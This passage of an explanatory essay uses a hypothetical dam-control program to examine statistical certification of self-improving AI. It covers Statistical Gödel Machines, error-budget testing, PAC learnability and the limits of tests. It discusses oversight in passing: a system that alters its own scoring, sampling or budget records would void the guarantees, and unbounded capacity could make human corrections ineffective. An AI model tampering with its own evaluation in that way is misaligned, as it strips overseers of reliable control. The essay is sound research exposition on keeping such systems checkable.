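Approximate accuracy is easier to guarantee than exact accuracy. One algorithm samples the terms of one argument and checks how many also belong to another. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a chance of failure δ, and the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is a finite-time guarantee for an average. The running time depends on a number σ that measures how distinct the arguments are. The bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/(ε²σ⁴), so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 4 and halving σ multiplies it by 16. If two very long arguments differ in only one term, σ is so small that the algorithm may never finish in practice.

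An accurate estimator can also give absurd answers. In a second test problem, regression combines three reasonable estimates of a sum of products of a matrix's entries. For some matrices that contain only zeros and a single 1, the combined estimate is negative, although the true sum can't be negative. A different way of combining the estimates avoids negative answers but isn't accurate. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't replace their original conditions, and that they have no condition they are satisfied with.

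Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, also defines expected values for questions that are too hard to compute, and proves that there are estimators with many of the properties of ordinary probability. Their average error over a distribution of questions exceeds that of any other efficient estimator by at most an amount that vanishes as the questions grow. This bound on the average doesn't limit the error on a single question, such as how the successor would manage the gates tonight.

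Christiano and colleagues describe one use that is close to the dam program's problem. Suppose a slow neural network is trustworthy, and a fast one behaves similarly on the data used to train both. Given an argument for why they agree, an estimator could examine the fast network's internal calculations on a new input and estimate what the slow network would do, without running the slow network. If the argument didn't apply to that input, the estimate could differ from the fast network's answer. The dam program could use such an estimator to judge its slower successor, but finding one remains an open problem.

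### Testing successors on an error budget

Yudkowsky preferred proof to statistical testing because the risks of many rewrites add up. If a bad successor has a 5% chance of passing a test, then among 365 bad successors tested independently, at least one will almost certainly pass. But a tester can divide a total error chance of 5% among all future tests, giving later tests smaller and smaller shares.

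Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to self-improvement in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a test. The system freezes the candidate rewrite, reserves a share of the error budget, and only then draws fresh samples. It adopts the candidate if the test succeeds and otherwise keeps the current version. A failed test also uses up its share of the budget.

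Let U be a version's average score over a fixed distribution of situations. Suppose that each test, whatever happened before it, approves a candidate that doesn't improve U with probability no higher than its share, and that the shares never add up to more than δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever adopting such a candidate is then at most δ. The proof adds up the shares, and it holds even when the results of earlier tests influence later candidates. If the definition of U stays the same and the system changes only by adopting approved candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average score never falls, however long the chain of successors. By contrast, Sam's theorem on timetables requires smaller errors at each step when the horizon is longer.

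One way to divide the budget is to give the tth attempt a share of 6δ/(π²t²). These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets about 3% and the hundredth about 0.0003%. Suppose the dam's owner scores each sampled evening between 0 and 1, and approves a successor if its average beats a fixed bar by at least 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

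n ≥ ln(1/share) / (2 × 0.05²)

which is about 700 samples for the first attempt and 2,540 for the hundredth. Comparing the successor with the current version on the same evenings takes four times as many samples, because the difference between their scores ranges from −1 to 1.

| Attempt | Samples against a fixed bar | Samples against the current version | Samples for a 95% chance of approving a true gain of 0.05 over the current version |
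|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 2,800 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 2,540 | 10,200 | 22,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,220 | 24,900 | 42,700 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because, with the smaller samples, a successor whose true advantage is exactly 0.05 would pass only about half the time. The required number of samples grows slowly with the number of attempts, but even the first attempt needs 2,800, which would take more than seven years at one evening a day. The owner could replay recorded evenings instead, but a successor that computes a thousand times longer would need as much computing time for 2,800 evenings as the current version needs for 2.8 million.

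### What the tests achieved

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that computes 36 integrals and can change how finely it divides them up. When the program relied only on a quick check of eight sampled problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, no runs did, and the average share of integrals solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. This took about nine times as many comparisons. However, ordinary tests at a fixed 5% level also led to no non-improving changes and took slightly fewer comparisons. When the program had to compute the integrals more precisely, the quick check alone led to none and did just as well.

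In simulations with random gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken approval from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the mistaken approvals it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it also blocked useful changes. When the larger gains were only 0.10, the system adopted 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 under the fixed 5% level, and ended with lower utility. By the tenth attempt, no test within the budget and limited to 512 samples could have had more than a 14.6% chance of approving a gain of 0.10.

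They also trained an image classifier and tested two proposed updates to it, each on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points and passed. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but did very slightly worse in the test, so the system kept the first. Wu and colleagues don't count several of their earlier training experiments as certified improvements. In one, 25 paired training runs showed an average gain of 2.35 points, but a lower bound on the true gain was −79.66 points.

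A shrinking budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the system will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes. To keep improving, it has to gather stronger evidence as it goes. A more lenient test could let the system get worse a little at a time. Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and colleagues with studying this problem in 2021 in medical software, which can deteriorate if regulators approve each update that is only slightly worse than the last. Wu and colleagues' test requires a real improvement over the current version.

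The theorem requires the program that runs the tests to stay outside the system's control, so that no approved change can alter the scoring, the sampling or the record of the budget. The dam program could therefore use the theorem to approve a new way of managing the gates, but not a successor with its own method of approving later successors. This restriction excludes much of what tiling theorems are meant to cover. A certificate for a frozen successor also doesn't cover later versions of it if it keeps learning.

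### Keeping the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn from a limited amount of data. Their standard is *PAC learnability* (short for "probably approximately correct"), which requires that for any chosen margin of error and chance of failure, some number of samples is enough to find a predictor within that margin of the best available, whatever distribution the samples come from. This is a finite-time guarantee if time is measured in samples.

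Suppose the dam program predicts whether the water will rise from the sign of a polynomial in a single measurement. A polynomial of degree 999 can match any record of 1,000 evenings on which the measurements all differ, even if coin tosses determined the outcomes, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next evening. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, each change looks like progress, but the degree may become so high that the program will never have enough data to learn.

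Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps PAC learnability if and only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of all the predictors it could reach through changes it would approve. For yes-or-no predictions, capacity is the largest number of cases that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. They propose a rule that approves a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. Under this rule, each approved change reduces the true error with high probability, and the final error exceeds the best available by an amount that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

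The result assumes that all data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the validation data are independent of the training data. An agent that keeps choosing changes by their scores on the same validation data would need to correct for reusing the data. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human oversight. If an agent's capacity can grow without limit, a finite number of human corrections may no longer affect how it behaves in new situations.

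### Beyond the sampled evenings

Statistical guarantees of this kind cover only conditions like those in the sample. If the owner tests the successor on records from 30 years without a major flood, the certificate doesn't limit what the successor would do during one. The successor can also change the conditions itself, because how it manages the gates tonight affects tomorrow's water level. Wu and colleagues report that SEA, a 2026 framework that builds on their method, does not prove safety when a system's own actions cause such shifts.

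A test can miss rare failures even when its sample is representative. Suppose the successor opens every gate by mistake on one evening in 10,000. A test on 2,800 evenings has about a 76% chance of missing this failure, and the owner would need about 30,000 evenings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The failure also lowers the average score by at most 0.0001, so a successor that is slightly better on all other evenings still qualifies for its certificate. Christiano and colleagues hope that a heuristic estimator could find such failures by analysing how a system works instead of waiting for them to occur.

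A test also has to end before the owner decides. If each score records only whether the water was in its safe range the next morning, the scores won't reflect silt that builds up behind the gates over ten years. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile given everything that follows, including the other rewrites it might have found by searching longer. Wu and colleagues don't make that comparison, so their certificate can be correct even if the handover turns out badly later.
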